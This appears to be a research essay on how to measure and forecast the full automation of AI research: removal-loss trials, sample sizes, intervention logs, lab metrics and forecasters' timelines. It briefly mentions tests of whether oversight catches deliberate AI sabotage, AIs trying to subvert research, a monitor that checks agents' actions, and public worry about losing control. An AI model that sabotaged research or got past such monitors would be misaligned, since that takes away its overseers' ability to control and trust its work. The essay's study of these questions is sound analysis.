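The closest substitute is to run one area of research without people for a fixed period. Suppose a lab gives its agents all its work on filtering training data for a year, including the decisions about what to try, and reassigns the people who did it. The lab could then estimate the removal loss in that area by comparing its progress with that of a similar area that kept its staff. If the agents kept improving the filters after they had finished the plans people left, the area would have reached at least adequacy.

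The lab should pick the area at random, because it would otherwise be tempted to choose one that suits AIs, with cheap experiments and a clear score. A harder problem is that people still work in the rest of the lab, where they improve the tools the agents use, post results the agents can read, and decide how much compute each area gets. Each of a lab's ten areas might therefore manage without people when tested alone, even though all ten could not manage without them at once.

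Anthropic's experiment with an open safety problem, in which agents far outperformed two human researchers, was something like a small test of human removability. But Anthropic gave the agents one problem instead of a whole research area, and no team combined people and agents. The result is therefore evidence of parity on that problem, but it doesn't show how much performance would drop if people were removed from a mixed team.

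### Assigning projects by lottery

A lab can get many more comparisons by randomising single projects. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI-only, human-only and mixed teams on AI research tasks. These three groups correspond to P(0, A), P(H, 0) and P(H, A), so one trial could estimate the removal loss and test whether AIs had reached parity, at least for single projects. A lottery should decide which team gets which project, because managers would otherwise probably give the AIs the easy ones.

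Chan and colleagues want the mixed teams to follow rules set in advance, which might let people review the AIs' work, redirect it or take over parts of it. These rules affect what it means if the mixed teams do better than the AIs alone. If people mostly review, the result shows that human review improves the research. If people and AIs work side by side without interacting, the result is not evidence about review.

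The lab also has to fix the number of human hours per project. Otherwise, researchers whose projects go to AI-only teams could spend their freed time helping the mixed teams, which would then do better than normal, and the trial would exaggerate the removal loss. The trial would understate the loss if the AI-only teams could read the mixed teams' discoveries or got more compute.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a much smaller scale. They took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

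Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and people may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, these cases are some of the most relevant evidence from 2026 against removability, because the agents could do the work of a research project without producing research that experts on the question would accept.

### How many projects a trial needs

Projects go well or badly partly by luck, so a trial needs enough of them for the luck to average out. Suppose the progress that a project makes has a standard deviation of 30% of the mixed teams' average. To show that the removal loss is below a tolerated slowdown, the number of projects needed in each group is about:

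n = 2 × 0.30² × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (tolerated slowdown − true loss)²

The 1.645 makes this a one-sided 5% test, so a lab whose true loss is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The 0.842 gives the trial 80% power, so a lab with the assumed true loss has an 80% chance of passing.

| Claim to establish | True loss | Projects per group |
|---|---|---|
| Loss below 25% | 0% | 18 |
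| Loss below 25% | 10% | 50 |
| Loss below 25% | 20% | 446 |
| Loss below 5% | 0% | 446 |
| Loss below 2% | 0% | 2,783 |

The lab with 300 researchers and 50,000 agents has a true loss of 10%, so it would need about 50 projects per group to show that it meets Cotra's 25% threshold. If each project takes three people three months, the lab can run 100 mixed projects at once and finish this trial in one quarter. A trial for Greenblatt's 5% threshold would take five quarters, even for a lab that would lose nothing without its people. By then, the lab would probably be using different AIs from the ones it started with.

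The trial could be much smaller if an AI-only team and a mixed team both attempted every project. If their results had a correlation of 0.8, about 90 pairs of results would be enough for the 5% threshold. The lab would have to stop the teams from copying each other.

A standard deviation of 30% of the average may be much too low, because many research ideas fail and a few successes may account for most of a lab's progress. Suppose one project in twenty succeeds, all successes are worth the same, and failures are worth nothing. The standard deviation is then about 436% of the average, and even the 25% threshold requires about 3,760 projects per group. A lab could reduce this number by scoring partial progress, but it would then rely on someone's judgement of which unfinished ideas were promising.

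### Why finding no difference proves little

Suppose the imagined lab runs only 18 projects per group and tests whether the mixed teams did better than the AIs. Even though its researchers add a tenth of its progress, the trial has only a 26% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. About three times in four, an executive could truthfully report that the lab had found no significant benefit from its researchers.

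This way of testing makes it easier for small trials to pass. The calculation in the table instead assumes that the researchers matter until the data rule out a loss as large as the limit, so a lab with too few projects fails.

If the two groups in the small trial had made the same average progress, the lab could say with 95% confidence that the removal loss was below about 16%. That would be enough for Cotra's threshold but not for Greenblatt's. With 446 projects per group, the upper limit would be about 3%. No trial can bring this limit down to zero, so a claim of zero contribution has to include it.

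### Who chose the projects

Even a very large trial of this kind can miss people's most valuable work. Suppose a lab has a hundred ideas and enough compute to pursue ten of them each month. A good idea is worth 10 units of progress and a bad one is worth nothing. Five of the ten are good when the researchers choose them, but only two are good when the AIs choose.

If the lottery takes place after the researchers have chosen the ideas, the agent-only and mixed teams get equally good ones. The agents may carry them out just as well as the mixed teams, in which case the trial correctly shows no difference. But if the researchers left, the lab's progress would drop from 50 units a month to 20, a removal loss of 60%.

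There is some evidence that AIs can help with such choices. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. This skill is useful to a lab with many ideas to choose from, but someone has to come up with the ideas first, and many choices in a lab concern goals that no benchmark measures yet.

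To include these choices in the trial, the lab would have to randomise whole budgets, giving AI-only groups and mixed groups the same compute each and letting them decide how to use it. This is a much better test of removability, but it gives far fewer comparisons. With six groups of each kind, the lab could test the 25% threshold with 80% power only if the standard deviation between groups was below about 16%. If each group commits to one main direction, the results will probably vary more than that.

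### Absences, departures and interruptions

Labs already get some evidence without running an experiment when researchers go on holiday, fall ill or join a rival. This is mostly evidence about the researchers' marginal product, because colleagues who stay can cover for those who leave. Who leaves also matters, as the dispute over Schultz's influenza test showed. For example, if researchers tend to quit when their projects are failing, progress may fall after they leave for reasons unrelated to their absence.

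A company-wide holiday comes closer to a removal test because it removes everyone at once, but it is probably too short for the agents to use up the plans they already have. If the agents stop on the second day, the lab learns more than if they keep working, provided it checks whether they needed an idea or only someone's permission.

Interruptions to the AIs could show how much a lab would lose without them, which is the other half of the parity comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the company had to limit work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Total allocation for this type of training therefore fell by only about 2%.

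These figures show how quickly a lab can switch to other experiments when some of its work is restricted. The restrictions barely showed in total compute, and this would have been true whether or not the replacement experiments were as valuable. The figures don't test parity, because OpenAI restricted the models that its researchers were studying, and because they measure computing rather than progress.

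### Records of human intervention

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because people direct the work under this definition, a lab could have such an intern and still be far from passing a removal test. OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

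The same announcement gives one of the few published figures on how often people step in. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI also found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

The intervention rate is very weak evidence of the removal loss, even on the tasks where it was measured. If people intervened in 55 out of 100 successful tasks, the agents alone would have succeeded at somewhere between 45 (if every intervention was essential) and all 100 (if none was necessary), so the removal loss could be anywhere from 0 to 55%.

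A lab could narrow this range with a cheap experiment. When an agent asks for help with a low-risk task, the system would sometimes tell it to use its own judgement instead of passing the question to a researcher. Comparing the results with and without researchers' answers would show how much the answers helped. This wouldn't cover cases where a researcher notices a problem that the agent has missed, so the lab would also need to withhold some of those corrections at random.

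OpenAI's figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and an AI classifier judged the rest. Agents probably need the least judgement on tasks with clear outcomes. Intervention logs can also miss human contribution, because a researcher who spends a month choosing the right question may never intervene in the agents' work on it. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's research agents wrote in August.

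Measures of how much work the agents do are even further from a removal test. According to OpenAI, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a higher company figure of 5.7. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but the company notes that its compute had grown a lot too.

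OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is closer to a removal criterion. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. A system that needs less human input may still need a lot, so OpenAI could reach this goal while its human researchers remained essential.

### Ratings of how automated the work is

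Anthropic used internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate its own work on Epoch AI's six-level scale for a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. More than 90% of the work was at the "leads" level or the one below it, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.

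By subtraction, people were still closely directing about two-thirds of the work. Since none of the work reached the index's top level, Anthropic didn't meet any definition that requires people to be absent. Whether it would pass a removal test depends on what the supervision adds, which the index doesn't measure. The lab might lose little without these people if they approve nearly everything unchanged, but it might lose a great deal if they catch one disastrous mistake a week.

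The ratings also depend on judgement. Epoch AI calls its scores "quite subjective" and suggests that better ones could come from internal benchmarks. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings for its index. This makes the exercise easier to repeat every few months, but any bias in how the models rate their own work would affect the result.

The scale is also limited because it is based on how people work now. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises key findings, which AIs might not need if they have other ways to communicate. If only a human can write a good memo, the task counts against automation even though it might be unnecessary without humans. New tasks could also appear once AIs run the lab, and a rating of current work would not include them.

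Anthropic publishes separate figures on the oversight of its agents, but these do not measure human contribution. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it. According to Mint, the monitor blocked only about one in 47,000 of the decisions it analysed in August. The monitor checks for dangerous behaviour, and an agent can spend a month on a hopeless experiment without doing anything dangerous.

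### What the staff believe

Researchers can answer questions that logs don't cover, such as whether the lab would run out of good ideas without them, but their answers are guesses about a lab that none of them has seen. The wide gap between Anthropic employees' sense of their own productivity and METR's estimate of the company's acceleration is a reason to distrust such guesses.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey's problems included its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

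METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discusses whether Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in L4" (L4 is a job grade) within three months. A reliable yes would show only that an AI could replace one employee at that grade while everyone else stayed. AI could already be making the lab much faster even if the answer were reliably no, and METR criticised Anthropic's argument for missing that possibility.

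A better survey would describe the removal test in full and ask each researcher how much progress the lab would lose. The lab could also ask them to predict the results of its project trials before it runs them. Their errors would show how far to trust their guesses about the whole lab, although someone who predicts single projects well may still be wrong about what happens when everyone leaves.

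### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics to track how far labs have automated AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. Most would be useful to a regulator, but they differ greatly in what they could show about whether people can be removed from the research.

| Metric | What it could show about removing people |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI research benchmarks | Whether AIs can do a given task alone |
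| AI-only, human-only and mixed teams compared | Removal loss and parity on the tasks tested |
| Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | Nothing about progress |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Nothing about progress |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | The lab's pace, but not who caused it |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | What staff believe |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the major choices |
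| How researchers spend their time | Where people still work, but not what the work is worth |
| Defects in AI output, by level of human review | A rough idea of what review adds |
| Attempts by AIs to subvert research | Nothing about progress |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Little, since a lab may keep people it could do without |
| How the lab divides its compute | How much AI labour it uses |
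| Compute as a share of research spending | Little |
| What AIs may do without approval | Where permission holds the AIs back |

Only the comparison of teams measures research with and without people, so it is the best candidate for detecting removability. It is also one of the more expensive metrics, because a lab has to recruit skilled people, design rules for how they work with the AIs and run matching tasks. Chan and colleagues note that the extra cost is minimal when a human baseline already exists and the lab only needs to add an AI-only group. Those two groups are enough to test for parity, but measuring the loss from removing people also requires mixed teams of humans and AIs.

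Benchmarks are easier to run but give less direct evidence. CORE-Bench, for example, gives an AI the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. A lab still needs its researchers if its AIs can't repeat an experiment, but AIs can pass this test without judging which experiment to run.

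The metric on high-stakes decisions could provide supporting evidence. The proposed survey asks whether people adopted the AI's recommendations without significant changes. If they did so for a year, they would resemble the chess player who always plays the engine's move, although they might still have been choosing which decisions to put to the AI. The defect records would also help if similar work received different levels of review. Labs probably review their riskiest work most carefully, so that work could contain the most defects even if the reviewers were very good.

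Spending shares are much less informative. If the imagined lab pays its 300 researchers $300 million a year and spends $10 billion on compute, compute accounts for 97% of the total. The other 3% could still pay for decisions that the lab can't make without the researchers. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure of how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This is closer to the strictest removal tests, which also exclude data contractors and outside researchers.

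They also warn that when AI takes over the last human task, such as setting the direction of research, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely change. Anyone using the metrics to detect full automation should therefore directly test the tasks that people still do, instead of waiting for an average to reach 100%.

### Who would check the result

A company may have reasons to hide the results of a team comparison, whatever they are. Chan and colleagues point out that if mixed teams do much better than AIs alone, this undermines the company's marketing of its agents. If AIs alone do better, the public may worry about unemployment or a loss of control. Companies might also understate how far they have automated research for fear of government intervention.

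The most thorough outside check so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR worked there from August to October and, according to Globaia, used internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to AP (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Globaia's summary refers more narrowly to progress on well-specified tasks. Both describe pace, so the estimate is evidence about thresholds such as OpenAI's fivefold speedup, not about removability.

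Readers can't fully check the estimate either. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator could have reached a different number from the same material.

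Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would be well placed to run a project trial. They could hold the lottery, check that both kinds of team got the same compute and record any help the AI-only teams received. They could then publish the removal loss and its margin of error without revealing what the projects were about.

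## How the criterion changes the forecast date

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra claims that a change of definition can double or triple the time until the median forecast date (the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance) for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. This is partly because the same delay is proportionally larger when the expected wait is short. If a stricter criterion takes two years longer to meet, the wait triples for someone who expected the looser one to be met in one year, doubles for someone who expected two years, and grows by only a tenth for someone who expected twenty.

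The number of years between the criteria is a matter of opinion, and several forecasters published theirs in 2026. In January, Cotra gave a probability for her 25% threshold, and later in the year she gave estimates for adequacy, parity and supremacy. Greenblatt gave probabilities for two criteria in his post for Redwood Research, and a rougher date in August in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. In May, Clark published a forecast for his own milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder, and their colleague Brendan Halstead added his own forecast when the project revised the update in August.

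| Criterion | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Cotra | 2026, after January | Within a couple of years |
| Parity | Cotra | 2026, after January | A couple of years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | Cotra | 2026, after January | Within a year of parity |
| Removal loss under 25% | Cotra | January 2026 | 10% by end of 2026 |
| Parity | Greenblatt | March 2026 | 30% by end of 2028; median early 2031 |
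| Removal loss of about 5% | Greenblatt | March 2026 | About 26% by end of 2028 |
| "Full automation", no threshold given | Greenblatt | August 2026 | Around 2030 or 2031 |
| AI builds its successor, no humans involved | Clark | May 2026 | 60% or more by end of 2028 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Median mid-2028 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | April 2026 | Median mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | Halstead | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030 |
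| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | Target of March 2028 |

OpenAI's date is a goal, and a company can set a goal it expects to miss. The Superhuman AI Researcher has no row because the AI Futures forecasters gave their personal August forecasts for other milestones: the Automated Coder, superintelligence, and TED-AI, which is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Someone who wants their date for AI research in particular has to guess a point between their dates for the Automated Coder and TED-AI.

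### One forecaster, several criteria

Cotra's own estimates support her claim. When she wrote, she put adequacy about two years away, parity about four and supremacy about five. The wait for parity is therefore twice as long as the wait for adequacy, and the wait for supremacy is two and a half times as long. Greenblatt reports her median for parity as early 2030, which is consistent with her four-year estimate. Her 25% threshold is somewhat stricter than parity and looser than supremacy, so by her estimates it can't be much more than a year from either.

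Her January forecast is consistent with a median several years later. She gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading company could lose its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, although she thought progress would basically halt if it lost them that month. She was allowing for a small chance that a lab would go from total dependence on its researchers to near-independence within a year.

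In the same January post, her probabilities fell quickly as the milestone became more demanding. She gave a 5% chance to an AI beating the world's leading expert in every domain by the end of 2026, and 2.5% to AIs being able to survive and multiply without humanity. Both milestones go well beyond AI research, but she made all three forecasts on the same day with the same beliefs, so the differences come from the definitions.

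Greenblatt's forecasts are the best evidence of how the tolerated slowdown affects a forecast, because he gives probabilities for two thresholds at the same date. For the end of 2028, he gives a 30% chance of parity and about a 26% chance that removing humans would slow research by no more than 5%. A lab that meets the 5% criterion will also have reached parity unless AI has barely sped it up. So if a lab reaches parity by the end of 2028, his forecasts imply about an 87% chance that it has also met the much stricter 5% criterion by then.

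Greenblatt's probability of parity rises from 30% at the end of 2028 to 50% in early 2031, or about 9 points a year if it rises evenly. At that rate, the four points correspond to a delay of roughly five months. His median for parity was almost five years away, so this delay would lengthen the wait by less than a tenth.

This is surprising given how much stricter the 5% criterion can be. In the earlier worked example, the AIs had to be about eight times as fast at the researchers' remaining work to get from parity to a 5% loss. Greenblatt must expect labs to achieve that improvement quickly, which fits his view that AI progress speeds up as research gets closer to full automation. Someone who expects AIs' research judgement to improve slowly should put the two dates much further apart.

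New evidence moved Greenblatt's forecast far more than the change of criterion did. In early 2026 he almost doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from around 15%, after new models exceeded his expectations and agents completed software projects that would take people months or years. He warns that his numbers aren't stable, and says he had moved towards longer timelines in the week before he published. The four-point gap between the criteria still has some meaning, because a change of mood would probably move both numbers together.

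Greenblatt's median has also changed more in wording than in date. In a comment on the forum copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, someone who appears to be Greenblatt gave early 2031 as the median for "full automation of AI R&D", with a 25% chance by about mid-2028. The same person then wrote that these numbers didn't reflect their current views very accurately and that their timelines had become slightly longer. In his Redwood post, Greenblatt gives early 2031 for parity, the weaker criterion. On the podcast in August he again spoke of full automation, without saying how much slowdown he would allow. A reference to "Greenblatt's 2031" is clearer if it specifies the criterion, though by his own numbers confusing them would probably change the date by only months.

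### Why subtracting one median from another misleads

Greenblatt's median estimate of the time between parity and TED-AI is about 1.75 years, even though his median date for TED-AI is about 3.5 years later than his median date for parity.

An invented example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose a lab is equally likely to reach parity in 2, 4 or 9 years. It then needs another 1, 2 or 6 years to bring its removal loss below 5%, and these are also equally likely, whatever happened before. That gives nine equally likely dates for the stricter criterion, in years from now:

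| | 1 more year | 2 more years | 6 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity in 2 years | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity in 4 years | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Parity in 9 years | 10 | 11 | 15 |

The median for parity is 4 years, and the median wait from parity to the stricter criterion is 2 years. But the median for the stricter criterion is 8 years, the middle of the nine dates. The two criteria's medians are therefore 4 years apart, twice the median wait. The gap is larger than the median wait because a long delay in either stage makes the stricter criterion late, while only a delay in the first stage makes parity late.

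In this example the two stages are independent. Greenblatt thinks they are linked, and that a lab that reached parity as early as mid-2028 would probably have a shorter wait afterwards. His 1.75-year figure is also conditional on parity coming before 2035, which excludes some of the slowest scenarios.

The same effect works in reverse when a forecaster gives waits instead of dates. Cotra's waits of two years, two years and one year add up to five years until supremacy. If those are her medians and each wait could turn out much longer, her median date for supremacy should be more than five years away, and the gap between her loosest and strictest criteria is larger than the sum of the waits between them.

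### One criterion, several forecasters

Kokotajlo and Lifland work for the same organisation and use the same model to forecast the same milestone, the Automated Coder. In April, Kokotajlo's median was a little over two years away and Lifland's was a little over four. Their different beliefs therefore nearly doubled the predicted wait, even though the definition was the same.

Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone would bring his date forward by about six months.

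Older forecasts from the same group varied just as widely. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) used a single milestone, the superhuman coder, but its April 2025 medians ranged from 2027 to 2032, depending on the method and the forecaster. When Lifland updated the model a month later, his median under one of the two methods moved from 2027 to 2029. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had.

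When forecasts use different criteria, it can be hard to tell how much of the gap between them comes from different beliefs about how fast AI is improving. Clark gives at least 60% to his milestone by the end of 2028, while Greenblatt gives 26% to a 5% removal loss by then. Read literally, Clark's milestone is close to adequacy, which Cotra also expects by about 2028, so he might agree with her about the technology. But he also writes that AI research "will be end-to-end automated", and if he means at something like the pace of a fully staffed lab, he is far more confident than either Cotra or Greenblatt.

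Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is about two and a half years earlier than Greenblatt's for research parity. A comment that appears to be Greenblatt's says that his forecast for the Automated Coder is close to Lifland's, though somewhat earlier. If so, he would expect the Automated Coder a little before mid-2030 and research parity perhaps a year later. Most of the gap between Kokotajlo and Greenblatt would then come from disagreement about when coding will be automated, and the rest from the difference between coding and research.

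Forecasters also make different assumptions about politics. The AI Futures Project decided in August to forecast what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Before that, some of its forecasters had explicitly made this assumption, while the project's documentation implied the opposite. Greenblatt's forecasts include ordinary regulatory obstacles but mostly leave out aggressive attempts to slow AI. Including such attempts would give later dates for every criterion.

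In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) forecasts fully automated AI research without specifying a threshold for it. He would be shocked to see it in 2026, finds it imaginable in 2027 and thinks it plausible in 2028 if current trends continue. In January, he had put each of these a year later. He also says nobody knows whether AIs would need the insight of a superstar researcher to improve themselves, or whether large numbers of fast but mediocre ones could manage. How much this uncertainty about the technology matters depends on the criterion. Mediocre AIs might meet a criterion of adequacy, but they would have more trouble replacing a lab's best people with almost no slowdown.

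Doubling a forecast also matters more in some cases than in others. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forum version of the August revision, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not drawn closer together as the date approached, and that the ratio between their remaining times had grown. Lifland replied that the ratio was a poor measure, because forecasts of one day and ten days would call for much the same action. He thought the absolute difference wasn't quite right either, since a gap of one year matters more when the event is near. The same applies to Cotra's claim, since a new definition that moves a date from one month away to three triples the remaining time but probably doesn't change anyone's plans.

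### What a change of wording did to a survey

The research group AI Impacts found a much larger effect of wording in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

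The forecast wait was 24 years under one wording and 93 under the other. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have held similar beliefs about AI on average, and the wording probably explains most of the gap.

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Perhaps people forecast a later date for occupations because "task" made them think of something like writing a program or folding laundry, while "occupation" made them think of a surgeon or a judge. Similarly, someone might give an early date for AIs that can do every research task and a much later one for AIs that can replace every researcher, without noticing that the second milestone adds little to the first.

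The survey also shows that a definition can matter even when the event is far off. Respondents thought both events were decades away, yet the change of wording shifted their forecasts by more than Cotra's doubling or tripling.

### Changing the threshold inside a model

With a model, we can change the threshold and keep every other assumption fixed. The August revision from the AI Futures Project includes a very simple model based on how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In Kokotajlo's version, AI already makes them twice as fast. The excess over normal speed, currently 1, doubles every five months, and the Automated Coder arrives when engineers are 20 times as fast. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

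In the project's full model, the required speedup is 32-fold. Using that figure instead of 20-fold in the simple model adds about three and a half months. If AI made engineers only 1.04 times as fast at the start, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait for a 20-fold speedup would be 44 months instead of 21. When ability grows exponentially, raising the required speedup by more than half delays the forecast date only a little, and the estimate of the AIs' current ability matters much more.

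Forecasts based on METR's time horizon are more sensitive to whether people stay. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that AIs always succeed at about a third of tasks at their 50% horizon, sometimes succeed at another third, and never succeed at the rest. A lab that keeps its researchers can give them the tasks that AIs never complete, but a lab that has dismissed them has to wait for better AIs, which Wiblin expects to take several more doublings of the horizon. If three doublings were enough and each took four months, AIs would meet the removal test a year later than a forecast based on the 50% horizon suggests.

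### Kwa's model, in which research is never fully automated

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes a simplified version of the AI Futures Model that Thomas Kwa built in February 2026, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa wanted a simpler model partly because the original is very sensitive to whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Changing that one parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, even with the same definition of Automated Coder.

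Kwa's model has three equations:

- R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ
- growth of S per year = R × S^(1 − β)
- f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

Here f is the share of research tasks that AIs can do, L is human labour, C is compute and R is the lab's research output. S is software efficiency, also called algorithmic efficiency. E is the level of C × S at which AIs can do half of the tasks.

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AIs can't do. When AIs can do half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour as before, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much. The AIs are so fast at their own tasks that these never hold up the work. The second equation describes how research output improves software, and β sets how much harder each improvement is than the last. The third describes how better software and more compute increase the share of automated tasks, at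 a speed set by v. A larger share then raises research output again.

Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around. He assumes that:

- AIs could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026;
- software efficiency was growing fivefold a year at that point;
- human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year;
- compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards;
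- 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, and β is between 0.3 and 1.

Running the model many times with values drawn from such ranges gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation (late 2032 in Kwa's summary, mid-2032 in his list of observations). The date depends most on β and v. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is only 2034. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact year.

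A rough calculation shows how the date depends on the percentage. Take the middle of Kwa's ranges for f and 1/v, and suppose that C × S keeps growing at its early 2026 rate of 13 times a year, which is 5 times 2.6. The dates are then:

| Share of tasks automated | Years from January 2026 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | Start of 2029 |
| 99% | 5.7 | Autumn 2031 |
| 99.9% | 8.2 | Spring 2034 |
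| 99.99% | 10.8 | Autumn 2036 |

The 99% date is about a year earlier than Kwa's median, so the shortcut isn't far off. The wait for 99% is nearly twice as long as the wait for 90%, and the wait for 99.9% is 2.7 times as long as the wait for 90%. Each tenfold cut in the remaining human tasks takes another two and a half years, so Cotra's claim holds in this model even for what sounds like a small change of definition.

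In this model, the automated share of tasks, f, approaches 1 as C × S grows but never reaches it, so people always have some tasks left. A strict zero-contribution criterion therefore has no forecast date, even with faster growth.

The removal test gives no date either. If everyone leaves, L is zero, so research output is zero even when AIs can do 99.99% of the tasks. The removal loss is therefore 100% in every year, and the lab never reaches adequacy. People also remain equally important at the margin, since 1% more human labour raises research output by about α percent (between 0.1% and 0.35% with Kwa's inputs) in both 2026 and 2035.

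Kwa left out full automation on purpose, as one of several conservative assumptions, to see how far AI research could speed up without it. He was not predicting that labs will always need people. His 2032 forecast is of how much of the work AIs will be able to do, not of when a lab could dismiss its researchers.

The AI Futures Model makes the opposite assumption for coding. Its automation curve has a nominal ceiling of 105%, so it crosses 100% at a definite level of ability. In the rough calculation above, AIs would never be able to do every task with a ceiling of 100%, but with a ceiling of 105% they would be able to after about four years, around the end of 2029.

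Kwa finds 105% somewhat arbitrary. The AI Futures Project replies in effect that a ceiling of exactly 100% would be unrealistic, because there would always be some important coding task that people do better than AIs. That seems right for coding in the long run, and probably for research as well, but it isn't a reason to choose 105% over, say, 101%. With a ceiling of 101%, the same calculation gives autumn 2031, almost two years later.

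Whether the last human tasks disappear affects these forecast dates more than it affects the pace of research. In most of Kwa's simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, even though the lab would still stop if its people left.

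## How the criterion changes what a takeoff forecast means

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from some early milestone to far beyond human ability, so its length depends on which milestone the forecaster picks. In Kwa's model, takeoff never begins if the forecaster measures it from the point when people no longer matter to AI research, but it is dramatic if measured from the point when AIs can do half of the research tasks.

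### One future, several takeoff lengths

Suppose a lab reaches adequacy in January 2028, parity in January 2030, a removal loss of 5% in July 2030, zero total human contribution in January 2031 and superintelligence in January 2032. Takeoff then lasts four years from adequacy, two from parity, eighteen months from the 5% loss and one year from zero contribution. An adviser who predicts a four-year takeoff and one who predicts a one-year takeoff may therefore expect the same events on the same dates, but count from different milestones.

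Tom Davidson's 2023 framework, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of takeoff, uses an older convention that starts the clock even earlier. It measures the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Davidson put the chance of this taking less than three years at about even, or about 30% when he counted only the tasks in AI research. He expected AI to take over research tasks sooner than other work, so the research clock starts earlier, when progress is slower. When AI can do only 20% of the tasks, a lab that needs all of them done would still stop without its people, so either clock could start years before adequacy.

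More recent forecasts differ in where they stop as well as where they start:

| Forecaster | Clock starts | Clock stops | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | AI can do 100% | 50% within 3 years |
| Cotra, 2026 | Adequacy | Supremacy | About 3 years |
| Cotra, 2026 | Parity | Supremacy | Within a year |
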